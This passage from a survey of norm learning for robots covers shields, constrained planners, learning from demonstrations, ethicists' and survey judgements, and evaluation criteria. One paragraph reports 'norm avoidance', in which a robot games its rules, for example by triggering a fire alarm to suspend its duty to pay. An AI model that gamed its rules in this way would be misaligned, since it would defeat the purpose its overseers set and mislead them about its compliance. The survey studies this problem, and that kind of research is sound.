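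*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) includes a fallback duty of this kind. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells to the opposite side. The centre cell is off limits unless a sign is green, and if the cube ends up there without permission, the arm must move it out. The researchers wrote these rules too. They compared three planners over 400 runs each.

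| Planner | Cube reached the goal | Cube kept out of the centre when required |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Subtracts a penalty for each violation | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discards forbidden actions | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The second planner penalised each violation as much as ending half a cell further from the goal. The planner that discarded forbidden actions had the best compliance, though far from 100%, mainly because its estimates of where the cube was or would go were often wrong. It reached the goal less often, partly because the sign could turn red after a violation. The rules then required the cube to be both inside and outside the centre, and a further rule resolved the conflict by making the robot stop moving.

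The researchers also changed the rules during a run, cancelling any permission to enter the centre and requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. In 112 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre with permission at that moment, so the change created a violation that was not the robot's fault. The fallback duty helped. Of all 152 cubes in the centre when the rules changed, with or without permission, 114 were out by the next step. A designer who revises a norm while robots are working needs a similar transitional rule.

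In Alcaraz's supervisor, stakeholders provide the norms, along with arguments for and against applying them in a given situation. An algorithm can learn from data some of the reasons for suspending a norm, but it does not learn the norms themselves. Alcaraz also describes "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms, for example by bringing about the condition that suspends one. If the duty to pay lapses when the fire alarm sounds, a robot might learn to set off the alarm, and a shield that checks only whether the robot leaves without paying would allow it.

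*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) applies the norm to the robot's whole policy rather than to single actions. A reward represents the robot's mission, and a formula with a probability threshold represents the norm. For the shop, the formula might require a probability of at least 0.99 that the robot pays before leaving. The algorithm improves the policy step by step to increase the expected reward, subject to the formula. It provably reaches a local optimum. The policy it finds satisfies the formula, but another compliant policy may have a higher expected reward.

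A threshold of 0.99 still allows one unpaid exit in a hundred. If no policy can reach the threshold, the problem has no solution and the designer must relax the norm. Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on sample MDPs with norms they supplied, and left conflicts between norms for future work.

### EvoPlan: from human recordings to a planner

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) connects most of the steps from human behaviour to a symbolic planner. The system learns constraints in signal temporal logic (STL) from each of two sets of human demonstrations: logs of real driving, and recordings of people steering robots along pavements by remote control.

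All the recordings show acceptable behaviour, so EvoPlan creates its own bad examples. It makes a recording worse in one respect, for instance by raising the speed, moving people closer to the robot, or having the car run a red light. EvoPlan uses ten of these alterations, and a language model adds one more for each recording. The researchers specify which direction is worse for each signal but not where the limit lies.

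A language model then proposes formulas and edits them over many rounds. The program uses the STL margin to give each formula the score

average margin on the demonstrations − λ₁ × average positive margin on the altered recordings − λ₂ × complexity

A good formula is therefore short, allows what people did, and excludes the altered versions. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

From the driving logs, EvoPlan learned to stop at red lights, to keep a minimum distance and time to collision from other vehicles, and to observe speed limits that depend on the lane. From the pavement recordings, it learned a formula with 17 clauses, all of which begin with "always". They include:

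- Keep at least 0.48 m from everything.
- Keep at least 0.6 m away unless there are three or more people around.
- Never be less than 0.42 seconds from colliding with a pedestrian.
- Never go faster than 2.6 m/s.

The clause about crowds resembles a real social norm, since people accept less space when a place is busy. Other clauses may describe the equipment. The limit of 1.0 on the operator's steering command is probably as far as the joystick goes, and the speed limit may be the robot's top speed. None of the 17 clauses involves the order of events. The grammar that EvoPlan searches has no "until", so it could not express ¬leave U paid directly.

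The bad examples mattered for choosing the clauses. With them, the formula rejected 45.7% of the altered recordings in the class it handled worst, and without them it rejected none in its worst class. The bad examples had little effect on the limits. When Nukapotula and colleagues varied the size of the alterations by a factor of 16, the limits changed by a median of 0.6%.

The alterations therefore contribute some knowledge of the norms. When the researchers left out every alteration involving crowd density, the formula kept only 4% of the improvement in detecting crowd-density violations that it had gained from the bad examples. Unless the demonstrations alone are enough, someone has to think of a kind of misbehaviour before EvoPlan can learn to reject it.

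The final formula is far from exact and rejects about 22% of the human demonstrations it was learned from. Nukapotula and colleagues also tested it on recordings of simulated robots moving among simulated people. It flagged 51.8% of the situations that led to contact and 22.3% of those that did not. Without the bad examples, it would have flagged 47.7% of the contacts, so they helped only slightly on this test.

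The formula was more useful as a shield. Nukapotula and colleagues first tried the driving rules on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark. About once a second, a vision-language model chose to accelerate, coast, brake or make an emergency stop. The shield predicted the result of each option a few steps ahead. If the chosen action would break a rule and a person or vehicle was close, the shield replaced it with the option that had the best margin.

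With the shield, collisions fell from 14 to 4 and red-light violations from 13 to 3, while completed routes fell from 32 to 30. In other versions of the shield, which gave some weight to the model's preference, collisions ranged from 4 to 9 without a clear pattern. The size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, though every version had fewer collisions than the unshielded driver.

The pavement rules were used to shield two programs that steered simulated robots around buildings with people in them. Over 1,839 trials each, the share of trials that ended in a collision with a person fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one program and from 30.1% to 5.2% for the other, with almost no change in how often the robots reached the goal. An early version of this shield checked only the space in front of the robot at the next step, and it missed people who were about to cross from the side. Checking five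 steps ahead in all directions reduced this problem.

The planner works with PDDL actions. A language model proposes a plan, and a program called VAL checks its preconditions and effects. If an action fails, VAL reports the action and the missing precondition, and the language model tries to repair the plan. A conventional planner did as well or better when the goal and the actions used the same terms, but EvoPlan did better when the terms differed, for instance when the goal was for something to be "heated" and the action was called "toast".

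Once the plan is valid, navigation software turns each action into a series of points on the floor, and EvoPlan checks this path against the learned formula. If the path breaks the formula, EvoPlan rejects it, keeps the part of the plan that passed, records a fact such as "this route is blocked", and plans again from there. EvoPlan also runs this check while searching for a plan, and uses the result to choose among candidate plans and repair them. The norm therefore affects the plan even though it is not in any action's preconditions.

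The researchers tested the whole system with the pavement rules in a simulated factory, where a robot carried out five missions among 9 to 15 pedestrians. It completed every route, but one mission had a collision, which happened where the crowd was densest and EvoPlan could not find an acceptable new path in time.

In two of the four collision-free missions, the robot came within 0.40 m and 0.37 m of a pedestrian, closer than the learned minimum of 0.48 m. A pedestrian can still walk towards the robot after the path has been checked. EvoPlan also monitors the robot as it moves, but this can only start a correction once the rule is broken.

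On the real robot, a simple distance monitor, not the learned rule, triggered all replanning, and did so whenever someone was within 1 m. In one run, the measured distance fell to about 2.5 cm, though the robot and the person did not touch. These experiments show that the robot can stop, switch to a new plan and carry on, but they do not show that a norm learned from people can govern how a robot acts around them.

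### What a guarantee covers

Every guarantee in this section depends on the robot correctly recognizing which propositions are true. A payment precondition prevents the planner from planning to leave while the goods are recorded as unpaid, but the robot can still leave with unpaid goods if it has wrongly recorded them as paid.

An automaton can make such errors worse because they persist in its state. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a payment in 1% of steps, independently each time, and the robot spends 100 steps in the shop. The automaton moves to "paid" after the first false report and stays there, and the probability of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A shield that checked for payment only at the door would be wrong 1% of the time. *Noisy Restraining Bolt* (2021) uses the detector's probabilities to adjust the robot's rewards, so the bolt need not treat a doubtful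 observation as certain.

These errors made rule violations more common in the cube experiment. Waldner and colleagues' planner estimated the cube's position from camera images and predicted where each push would move it. The average error was 3.1 cm in cells 13.3 cm wide, but one error in ten was at least half a cell. The planner that discards forbidden actions followed all the rules in 64.7% of runs with these estimates and in 93% with exact positions from the simulator. Adding a 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7% when the planner used estimates.

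The errors also created false duties. The planner concluded 129 times that the cube had to leave the centre, but in 68 of these cases the cube wasn't in the centre. In a shop, a robot with a similar problem might go back and pay twice. Nukapotula and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests in simulated buildings because the simulator gave the shield people's exact positions, so a real robot would probably do worse.

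Even with perfect sensors, someone has to decide what a proposition means. The planner that discards forbidden actions kept the whole cube out of the centre in 65.5% of runs, but it kept the cube's midpoint out in 94.8% of the same runs. Similarly, if a robot must not leave a shop without paying, someone has to decide whether it has left when its front wheels cross the threshold or only when all of it is outside. Even when the rule is learned from demonstrations, researchers make this choice as they label the recordings.

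Finally, a guarantee applies to the formula in the controller, which may differ from the norm people hold. A proof that the robot always satisfies the formula does not show whether a clause is missing or wrong. Nukapotula and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are relative to the learned constraint, and that this constraint covers only norms their signals and alterations can represent.

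Strict enforcement makes some of these mistakes more harmful. Scheutz and Little's program, for example, learned an obligation to put food in the basket. If a planner had to satisfy this obligation before the robot could leave, a robot that found nothing suitable would have to take something anyway or stay in the shop. A small penalty for breaking the rule would let it leave empty-handed, but a small penalty for not paying would also let it leave without paying if it had enough to gain. A designer could therefore use preconditions or shields to enforce the rules that people have checked, and start with penalties for rules learned only from recordings.

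## What can demonstrations not teach, and what can be added to them?

A learned rule has to be checked against something other than the recordings it came from. For example, if every carer in a nursing home reads the residents' letters before handing them over, a program that learns from these carers will treat reading the letters as permitted.

### From what people do to what they ought to do

Facts about what people do never logically imply, on their own, what anyone ought to do. Philosophers call this general problem the is-ought gap. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) applies it to machines that learn values by observation. An engineer could try to close the gap with the premise that machines ought to share our values, whatever they are. The argument would then be valid, but the premise is itself an "ought", and Kim and colleagues ask what facts could justify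 it.

Choosing better demonstrators has limited benefit. Kim and colleagues cite research on "bounded ethicality", in which people act against their own moral beliefs without noticing. For example, a manager who sincerely rejects prejudice may still favour applicants from a familiar background. Choosing good demonstrators also requires a standard of goodness, and learning that standard from the demonstrators would be circular.

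Kim and colleagues propose that ethical theory should supply the principles and observation the facts needed to apply them. They start from an "action plan", C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), which means that agent a takes the reasons C to justify the action A. Each ethical principle turns the plan into a test proposition, which has to be true for the plan to be ethical. One of their three principles is that people must be able to act on their reasons even if everyone else with the same reasons does likewise:

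◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren whenever it would shorten the trip, emergency or not. If all ambulance drivers did this, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, which would then no longer shorten any trip. In that case the test proposition is false and the plan is unethical. Researchers can investigate empirically whether other drivers would ignore the sirens.

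The other two principles require an agent to choose the action with the greatest expected benefit for everyone affected, and to respect other people's autonomy. Kim and colleagues do not defend the three principles at length, and they report no experiments.

Their test is hard to apply to a rule inferred from behaviour, because it starts from the agent's reasons. A recording may look the same whether a driver uses the siren because a patient is dying or because the driver wants to get home early. A person would have to supply the reasons before anyone could test the rule.

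Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz had already suggested using written ethical rules to limit what a machine learns from observation. Kim and colleagues agree but ask what the machine should still learn within those limits. It can learn facts without a problem, but if it learns further norms, the is-ought gap returns.

### Right by luck

Olson (2022) makes a related argument about luck in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay on the day of its release because Twitter users had taught it to post abuse. Olson argues that a program like Tay would have no better grounds for its beliefs if its teachers had been decent. It would be right only by luck, because it would have learned the opposite just as readily from worse teachers. Similarly, a program that learns from respectful carers to touch patients only with their consent has the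 right rule only because of who the carers were.

Olson's remedy is to give the learner moral "guard rails", a small set of fixed principles such as one against harming people. The learner tries to justify each norm it picks up by tracing it to one of these principles. If a norm conflicts with a principle, the learner records it as something people believe but does not adopt it. A robot that watched carers drag residents along by the wrist would therefore record this as a local practice but not copy it.

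No amount of data may override the principles. Olson therefore rejects training a program on carefully chosen examples and then letting it keep learning in the world, because someone could easily feed it millions of bad examples until they outweighed the good ones.

Olson also proposes a test, based on questionnaires that psychologists use to study how children distinguish morality from convention:

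1. Train the program on situations with correct judgements, such as that one should not hit people with a bat.
2. Ask it whether various actions are acceptable, and why. It may answer that it is uncertain.
3. Train it again on the same situations with the judgements reversed, along with some false exceptions, such as that harming people is fine in a coffee shop.
4. Ask the same questions again.

The program should change its answers about conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, but not about harm. A learner without fixed principles would change both. Olson did not run this test in the 2022 paper.

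Guard rails protect a robot's principles, but the robot can still be wrong about the facts it needs to apply them. Olson accepts that a machine has to learn from experience what counts as harm, and recordings can be misleading about that too. If residents with dementia rarely complain when carers pull them by the wrist, a robot might learn that this doesn't hurt them, and the principle against harm would not stop it from doing the same. Olson (2025) still says that healthcare robots do not understand how their actions affect human well-being.

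Guard rails also give authority to whoever writes them. Olson considers the objection that this only ranks the programmers' opinions above everyone else's, and compares it to the objection to basing morality on divine commands. Olson replies that the principles should be abstract enough to depend little on any one society, but does not claim to have settled the objection. Abstraction also makes the principles less useful on their own. The written rule in Sulc's experiment, that a car must never be on a crossing at the same time as a pedestrian, is narrow, but a program can apply it without first working out what harm is.

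### Where custom is enough

The is-ought objection is weakest for social conventions. As Olson points out, nobody can work out from moral principles that people wear suits to business meetings, so a newcomer has to learn this from others. Malle and colleagues define norms partly by practice, so observing what people do and demand of each other is good evidence that a norm exists.

Custom can also affect what is morally right. Kim and colleagues give the example of turning onto a busy road from a side street. In some parts of the world, drivers pull out without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere the same move could cause an accident, so the principle of doing the most good requires drivers to wait. A self-driving car with this principle built in would still need to observe which custom applies.

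This defence of learning from practice shows only that a norm exists, not that anyone should follow it. Suppose the staff of a nursing home talk to relatives as if a resident with dementia were not in the room, and frown at a new colleague who speaks to the resident directly. Ignoring the resident is then a norm under Malle and colleagues' definition, but a robot should not adopt it.

Demonstrations also show how people treat each other, but Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may expect machines to follow different norms. A patient who is glad when a nurse holds their hand may not want a robot to do it, and a robot cannot learn that preference from recordings of nurses.

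Finally, a recording of behaviour alone may not show whether people demand that behaviour of each other, which is what makes a habit a norm. *NormGym* uses arbitrary norms and lets agents break them, so a learner has to notice which actions bring a public sanction. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) instead learns norms from sentences and separates what is normal from what people ought to do.

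### The letter and the purpose of a rule

Even when people ought to follow a norm, demonstrations may not show its purpose. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning are not enough on their own to capture it. They recommend combining these methods with common-sense inference.

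Suppose every recorded carer knocks, waits a moment and then enters, and all the residents in the recordings can hear. A program may learn the rule "never enter without knocking first". The carers' behaviour fits this rule, but it also fits the rule's purpose, which is to give residents a chance to get ready or to refuse. If a deaf resident moves in, a robot that knocks and walks in follows the rule without giving the resident that chance. Flashing a light and waiting would give the resident the chance, but it would break the rule.

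According to Scheutz and Little, one advantage of explicit norms is that a robot can cite them to justify its actions. The robot that startled the deaf resident could give an accurate justification this way, but it would be irrelevant. Recordings of carers visiting deaf residents would help, unlike more recordings of residents who can hear, but the program might learn only a second rule about lights, without connecting it to the first.

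Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, suggest that a robot does not need to store the whole norm internally. They argue that norms depend partly on cues in the surroundings and on the people involved, who may have to negotiate what an incomplete rule requires. The deaf resident, for example, could tell the robot how to announce itself. This would give the resident some authority over the norm, which seems right because the norm exists to protect them.

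### Adding a rule to a demonstrated movement

A demonstrator often knows a rule that their demonstration doesn't show. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, let the demonstrator add such a rule afterwards. The rule must be written in LTL, although they suggest other software could translate it from ordinary language.

Their program trains a neural network to produce a movement by minimizing the sum of an imitation loss and a constraint loss. The imitation loss is the average squared distance between the robot's movement and the demonstrated one. The constraint loss measures how far the movement is from satisfying the formula. If the formula says a condition must "always" hold, the constraint loss is a smoothed version of the worst shortfall at any moment. For example, if the robot must always keep its squared distance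 from an obstacle at 0.1 or more, and this value falls to 0.04 at the closest point, the loss is about 0.06. For "eventually", the smallest shortfall is used instead, because the condition only has to hold once. Smoothing lets the program calculate which small changes to the movement would reduce the loss.

A movement that obeys the rule from one starting position may break it from another. So during training, the program searches near each recorded situation for the variation in which the current movement breaks the rule most severely, or comes closest to breaking it, and trains on that variation too.

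Innes and Ramamoorthy first tested this on software-generated curves. When they added a rule to avoid an obstacle, the average constraint loss fell from 0.0695 to 0.0003, while the imitation loss rose from 0.0046 to 0.0127. A speed limit was much harder to add, and its loss fell only from 0.0098 to 0.0090. Training on difficult variations helped most with a rule to stay within fixed bounds, reducing the loss in new situations from 0.0022 to 0.0002. The improvement was small for the other rules.

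The researchers then used virtual-reality controllers to steer a real robot as it poured rubber ducks from a cup into a container. It was hard to see from a distance when to tip the cup, and the demonstrators often tipped it too early. The researchers added the rule "Don't tip the cup until you are close to the container", which reduced the constraint loss from 0.0833 to 0.0038. They do not report how many ducks the robot spilled before and after adding the rule.

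The robot delayed the final tip, but it also moved the cup towards the container sooner, so the rule about holding the cup upright stopped applying earlier. This is harmless in the duck-pouring task. But under a norm such as "do not raise your voice unless you are next to the patient", a robot using the same solution would move close to the patient and shout.

A demonstrator can add a rule to fill a gap they know about, and the rule then rests on their own authority. This doesn't answer the is-ought objection, because someone with bad habits may also write bad rules. The robot also isn't guaranteed to follow the rule, since the program weighs it against staying close to the demonstration.

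### Cases judged by ethicists

If experts can judge a description of a dilemma, nobody has to act it out. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that collects ethicists' judgements on particular cases and uses ILP to turn them into a general principle. The positive examples are therefore judgements about what would be right rather than recordings of what somebody did.

The program uses whole numbers to rate how far each action satisfies or violates certain duties. A case compares two actions by subtracting the numbers for the worse action from those for the better one. In an example from Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, a patient refuses medication and a robot must decide whether to notify an overseer.

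| Action | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | +1 | −1 |
| Do not notify | −1 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | −2 |

Notifying is ethically preferable here because preventing harm matters more. The program also reverses each case to get a negative example. It starts with a principle that prefers any action to any other, then raises the minimum differences the principle requires until the principle excludes all negative examples. If this also excludes a positive example, the program adds another clause to cover it.

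From several such cases, it learned that notifying is preferable if at least one of the following is true:

- Notifying is better at preventing harm by at least 1.
- Notifying is better at providing benefit by at least 3.
- Notifying is worse by at most 1 on harm, at most 3 on benefit and at most 1 on autonomy.

The refusal in the table meets the first condition. If the medicine only made the patient slightly more comfortable, the differences might be 0 for harm, +2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. Then none of the conditions would be met, and the robot would respect the refusal.

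A principle learned from a few cases can fail badly in new ones. The *GenEth* program used six cases to learn a principle for when a car should take control from its driver. The principle ranks one action above another if it is better at staying in lane, or if it is better at preventing harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the automatic control would steer the car back. Taking control is better for staying in lane, and leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm, so the principle ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything an assisted-driving system might meet, and expect more cases to refine the principle.

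To evaluate the program, five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time; without that ethicist, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases the program had learned from, so the result is stronger evidence that ethicists agree than that the principles generalize.

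Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, connect such a principle to a small humanoid robot for elder care. The robot can charge, remind the patient to take medication, engage with the patient, warn, notify an overseer or look for a task. Its perceptions include a low battery, the time for a medication reminder, and a patient who has refused medication or not moved for a long time. From these, it calculates how far each of the six actions would satisfy seven duties. In one situation, reminding the patient scores +1 for honouring commitments but −1 for staying ready and −1 for doing good. The principle ranks reminding above the other five actions, so the robot gives the reminder.

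A shield only blocks actions, but the principle can also prompt them. Anderson and Anderson imagine a care robot called ETHEL that visits residents and offers help because its duty to do good currently comes first. When a resident postpones his medicine, ETHEL accepts this. After he ignores a second reminder, and a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain, it tells a nurse. The example shows how the same refusal can call for different actions as the stakes change.

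The method covers dilemmas that are too rare or too dangerous to demonstrate. It also partly answers the is-ought objection, because it starts from judgements about what is right. Those judgements rest on the authority of ethicists. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) expect experts to reach a consensus in many areas, because they think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. Where ethicists disagree, Anderson and Anderson would not let a machine decide.

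Kim and colleagues doubt that ethicists deserve this role. They cite studies that found professional ethicists as vulnerable as anyone else to bias and irrelevant factors when judging particular cases. Agreement among five ethicists may therefore reflect a shared bias. Someone also has to choose the numbers, and if those numbers understate the harm of a missed dose, the robot will apply a good principle to the wrong facts.

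### Asking the public, or a language model

Surveys instead draw on the authority of the community. DARPA (2017), the US defence research agency, reported on a project on norms led by Malle at Brown and Tufts universities, and imagined a robot behind a library desk asking people to be quiet. Researchers can use a survey to ask people directly whether phone calls are forbidden in the library.

In 2017, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle learned norms from survey answers with a belief-theoretic method, which represents uncertainty as a range instead of a single number. As a simplified example, suppose six out of ten people say that phone calls are forbidden in the library, one says they are allowed and three don't know. The support for a ban is then between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on how one counts the undecided. This keeps ignorance separate from disagreement, whereas a plain average would combine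 them.

Robohub argues that discussions of robot ethics too often focus on academics, engineers and lawmakers, and that the potential users of care robots should be asked, since the robots' success will depend on whether users accept them. In its scenario, an elderly woman named Annie refuses her medication.

Users' answers are good evidence of what conduct they would accept from a robot, but they may accept conduct that is wrong. Olson counts Sarathy and colleagues' program among the purely empirical ones, which would learn a bad norm if enough respondents approved of it. People may also answer a question about Annie differently from how they would act if she were their mother.

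Language models can supply rules without a new survey. In 2025, Sermanet and colleagues used them to write "robot constitutions", which are lists of rules for a robot's behaviour. Language models could fill gaps that recordings leave, because people have written a great deal about emergencies, exceptions and the reasons for rules. For instance, a model could add an exception to the knocking rule for when a patient has fallen.

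Such rules carry the authority of the people who wrote the model's training texts and of the company that chose the texts and trained the model, but perhaps no one in either group has approved a given rule. The is-ought objection also applies, because a model trained on text learns what people have written about right and wrong, and those people may be mistaken.

Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024) reports that companies are exploring the use of language models to generate robots' actions directly, and that Scheutz prefers the term "norm alignment" to "value alignment" for the resulting problem. The norms relevant to a home robot include the household's own, which may differ from any that are common in the model's training texts. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests whether robot models follow stated household rules that reverse custom, such as serving children before their elders,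 but a family with such a rule would still have to tell the robot about it.

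## By what criteria would such a project count as a success?

Researchers use at least seven criteria to judge whether a robot that follows rules supplied by carers, ethicists or households is good enough. A robot can meet some of these criteria while failing others.

Suppose a program learns from 200 recordings of human carers bringing towels to residents' rooms in a nursing home. The home's norm is not to enter until the resident answers, except in an emergency. In every recording, the resident called out within a few seconds, and the carer went in at least five seconds after knocking. The program had no proposition for whether the resident had answered, so it instead learned never to enter until at least five seconds after knocking. A robot then works with this rule for a month.

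| Criterion | How to measure it | Result for the towel robot |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the demonstrators | Compare its choices with the carers' in recordings kept back from training | Same action in 99% of steps |
| Recovering the true rule | Compare the learned formula with the rule the demonstrators followed | Wrong rule |
| Few violations at little cost to the task | Count violations and completed deliveries | 1,000 deliveries; none broke the learned rule, but 60 broke the home's norm |
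| Holding up in new places | Repeat the count somewhere else | No deliveries in a wing with curtains instead of doors, because the robot cannot knock on a curtain |
| Being readable and correctable | Ask people to find and fix a mistake | The manager spots the mistake at once, and a programmer fixes it in a day |
| Formal proof of compliance | Prove that every run of the controller satisfies the formula | Proved for the learned rule |
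| Acceptance | Ask the people affected | Relatives like the robot; residents who woke to find it in their room do not |

### How a robot can pass and still fail

The 99% match means very little. In a delivery of 100 steps, 99 might be driving along corridors and only one opening the door. A robot that always opened the door at the wrong moment would still match the carers 99% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by scoring only the moments when the norm makes a difference, but even a robot with a perfect score would have copied any bad habits the carers showed in those moments.

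Researchers can check whether a program has recovered the true rule only if they know that rule, which is one reason so many experiments use software demonstrators. With human demonstrators, the nearest substitute is the rule people state when asked, which they don't always follow. Even a program that recovers the demonstrators' rule exactly can have learned a bad rule.

The number of violations depends on who wrote the rule for counting them. Evaluators also need to count completed tasks, because a robot that stays at its charging station will break few rules. Even the two figures together can mislead. If a robot completes its task in 60% of trials and follows the norm in 60% of trials, it could do both in anywhere from 20% to 60% of them.

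A new place is a hard test only if it differs in a way that matters to the norm. The towel robot would have passed in a second building with different corridors, as long as that building also had doors and alert residents. A robot can also apply a rule in places where the rule is wrong. In a home where residents want their towels left outside, a robot that knocks, waits for an answer and walks in breaks a local norm.

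Readable rules can be deceptive because people read the words and not the sensors behind them. "Knocked" looks clear, but the proposition might become true whenever a microphone picks up a thump. Planting a mistake and seeing whether people find it is a better test than asking whether they understand the rules. After any correction, researchers need to repeat the other tests, since a change to one rule can affect behaviour elsewhere.

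The proof covers only the learned rule, so the robot provably waits five seconds before walking in on someone who is asleep.

Acceptance is the hardest criterion to interpret. In an interview with Brown University (2014), the psychologist Bertram Malle described experiments to test, once a prototype existed, whether people trust the robot's judgements, find its explanations convincing, and would put their loved ones in its care. Relatives would answer the last question, but the residents have to live with the robot. People may also accept a robot because it is polite or because the care home is short of staff, while others may refuse one that behaves perfectly.

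### Moral competence and norm competence

Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, think there is no single criterion of success. They divide moral competence into five elements that people expect of each other, and suggest what might convince people that a robot has each one.

| Element | What might convince people | The towel robot |
|---|---|---|
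| Norms | It knows which norms apply in which situation, and can learn new ones | One rule for every room |
| Vocabulary | It has words for norms, for violations, and for responses such as blaming and forgiving | None |
| Judgement | It notices violations and considers their causes and the person's intentions | None |
| Decision | It uses norms to choose between actions, and changes its choices when people blame it | Plans within its rule, but learns nothing from complaints |
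| Communication | It expresses criticism appropriately and explains its own behaviour | Could at most cite its rule |

One of their examples shows how much judgement adds to a rule. Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, and about 75% of people assume she did it on purpose. It looks like theft if they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, but like an accident if they learn that she forgot to take it off before leaving the fitting room. A robot whose only rule is that nobody may leave with unpaid goods would detect the same violation in both cases.

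Malle and Scheutz expect people to treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have a system of norms and at least one of the other elements. This is a prediction about people's beliefs, and Malle and Scheutz say their framework does not determine what "true" moral competence is. A robot could therefore meet the standard by appearing more competent than it is.

The 2019 paper by Malle and colleagues sets out more technical requirements for norm competence:

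- The robot distinguishes kinds of norm. Prescriptions give it goals, permissions confirm the goals it already has, and prohibitions stop it from pursuing a goal in a forbidden way.
- It recognizes what situation it is in and activates the norms for that situation.
- It estimates how many people follow each norm.
- It estimates how strongly people demand that others follow it, since "frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden". One version of this scale runs from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed).
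- When norms conflict, it uses these demands as weights, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner does.
- It organizes its norms, perhaps as a network with the most important or most widely shared ones at the centre.

A robot that learns only from recordings will have trouble meeting several of these requirements. Malle and colleagues point out that an observer usually can't see people complying with a prohibition. They also doubt that observation alone can show how widely people follow a norm, so they suggest that the designer supply a starting value and let the robot ask people.

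Their early research also suggests that an evaluation needs many scenes. When they asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday places such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms were specific to the place. The eight leading norms ranged in prevalence from 94% to 21%, so an evaluator also has to decide how much agreement is enough to count a norm as correct.

### Explaining a violation

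When a robot breaks a norm, people can hold it to account only if it can tell them which norm it broke, why, and what it would otherwise have done. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes a program that derives these answers from the same LTL rules the robot plans with. The researchers wrote those rules themselves instead of having the robot learn them from demonstrations.

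In their example, a robot goes shopping for an owner who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It has two rules for each object:

- F(leftStore ∧ holding): leave the shop with the object at some point.
- G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought): never be outside the shop with the object without having bought it.

The rule against stealing has strict priority. The robot buys the glasses and leaves, and the owner asks why it didn't leave with everything. The program answers in four steps:

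1. It checks that the question is based on fact. If the owner had asked why the robot bought nothing, the answer would be that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether the robot could have done what the owner has in mind. If the owner had asked why it didn't buy everything, the answer would be that this was impossible.
3. It temporarily makes the owner's alternative the most important rule and plans again. This gives the best way of leaving with both objects, which is to pick up both, buy the watch and walk out with the glasses unpaid for.
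4. It compares the rules broken in the real and the imagined plan, and looks for the smallest set of facts that proves each violation. For the theft, three facts are enough: at the last step the robot has left, is holding the glasses and has not bought them.

The robot then replies that it could have left with everything, but only by breaking a more important rule. If the owner asks which rule, the robot describes the theft.

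Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (2019), turned such answers into English and had people rate the dialogues online. Readers found the dialogues clearer than two simpler versions and felt they understood better how the robot worked. Their trust in the robot was also higher than with one of the simpler versions. All three versions used the same underlying explanations, so the study tested the wording and not the method of finding explanations, as the 2020 paper acknowledges.

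The method works only if the outcome of every action is certain, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of rules. It also assumes that the robot has done the best it could under its rules, so it cannot explain accidents. Malle and Scheutz note that people expect reasons for an intentional violation, but for an unintentional one they expect a cause and an account of what could have prevented it. A robot that drops the glasses because its gripper slipped would need to give the second kind of explanation.

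A robot's explanation can be accurate without excusing what it did, as with the robot that startled the deaf resident. But if the towel robot tells a resident that it knocked and waited five seconds, the resident learns which rule is wrong. Because the robot plans with the same rule it cites, correcting the rule will also change what it does.

In slides for the 2020 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues describe their long-term goal as agents that learn readable objectives from language and behaviour, act competently on those objectives even when they conflict, explain themselves to human teammates, and correct their objectives if necessary. This goal covers several of the criteria but leaves open who decides that an objective needs correcting.

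### The moral Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A moral Turing test does the same with moral questions. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* traces the recent debate to a 2000 paper by Allen and colleagues, which made imitation central, as in Turing's test. This approach is attractive because nobody has to settle which ethical theory is right. If people cannot distinguish the machine's moral answers from a person's, the machine meets the standard we apply to each other.

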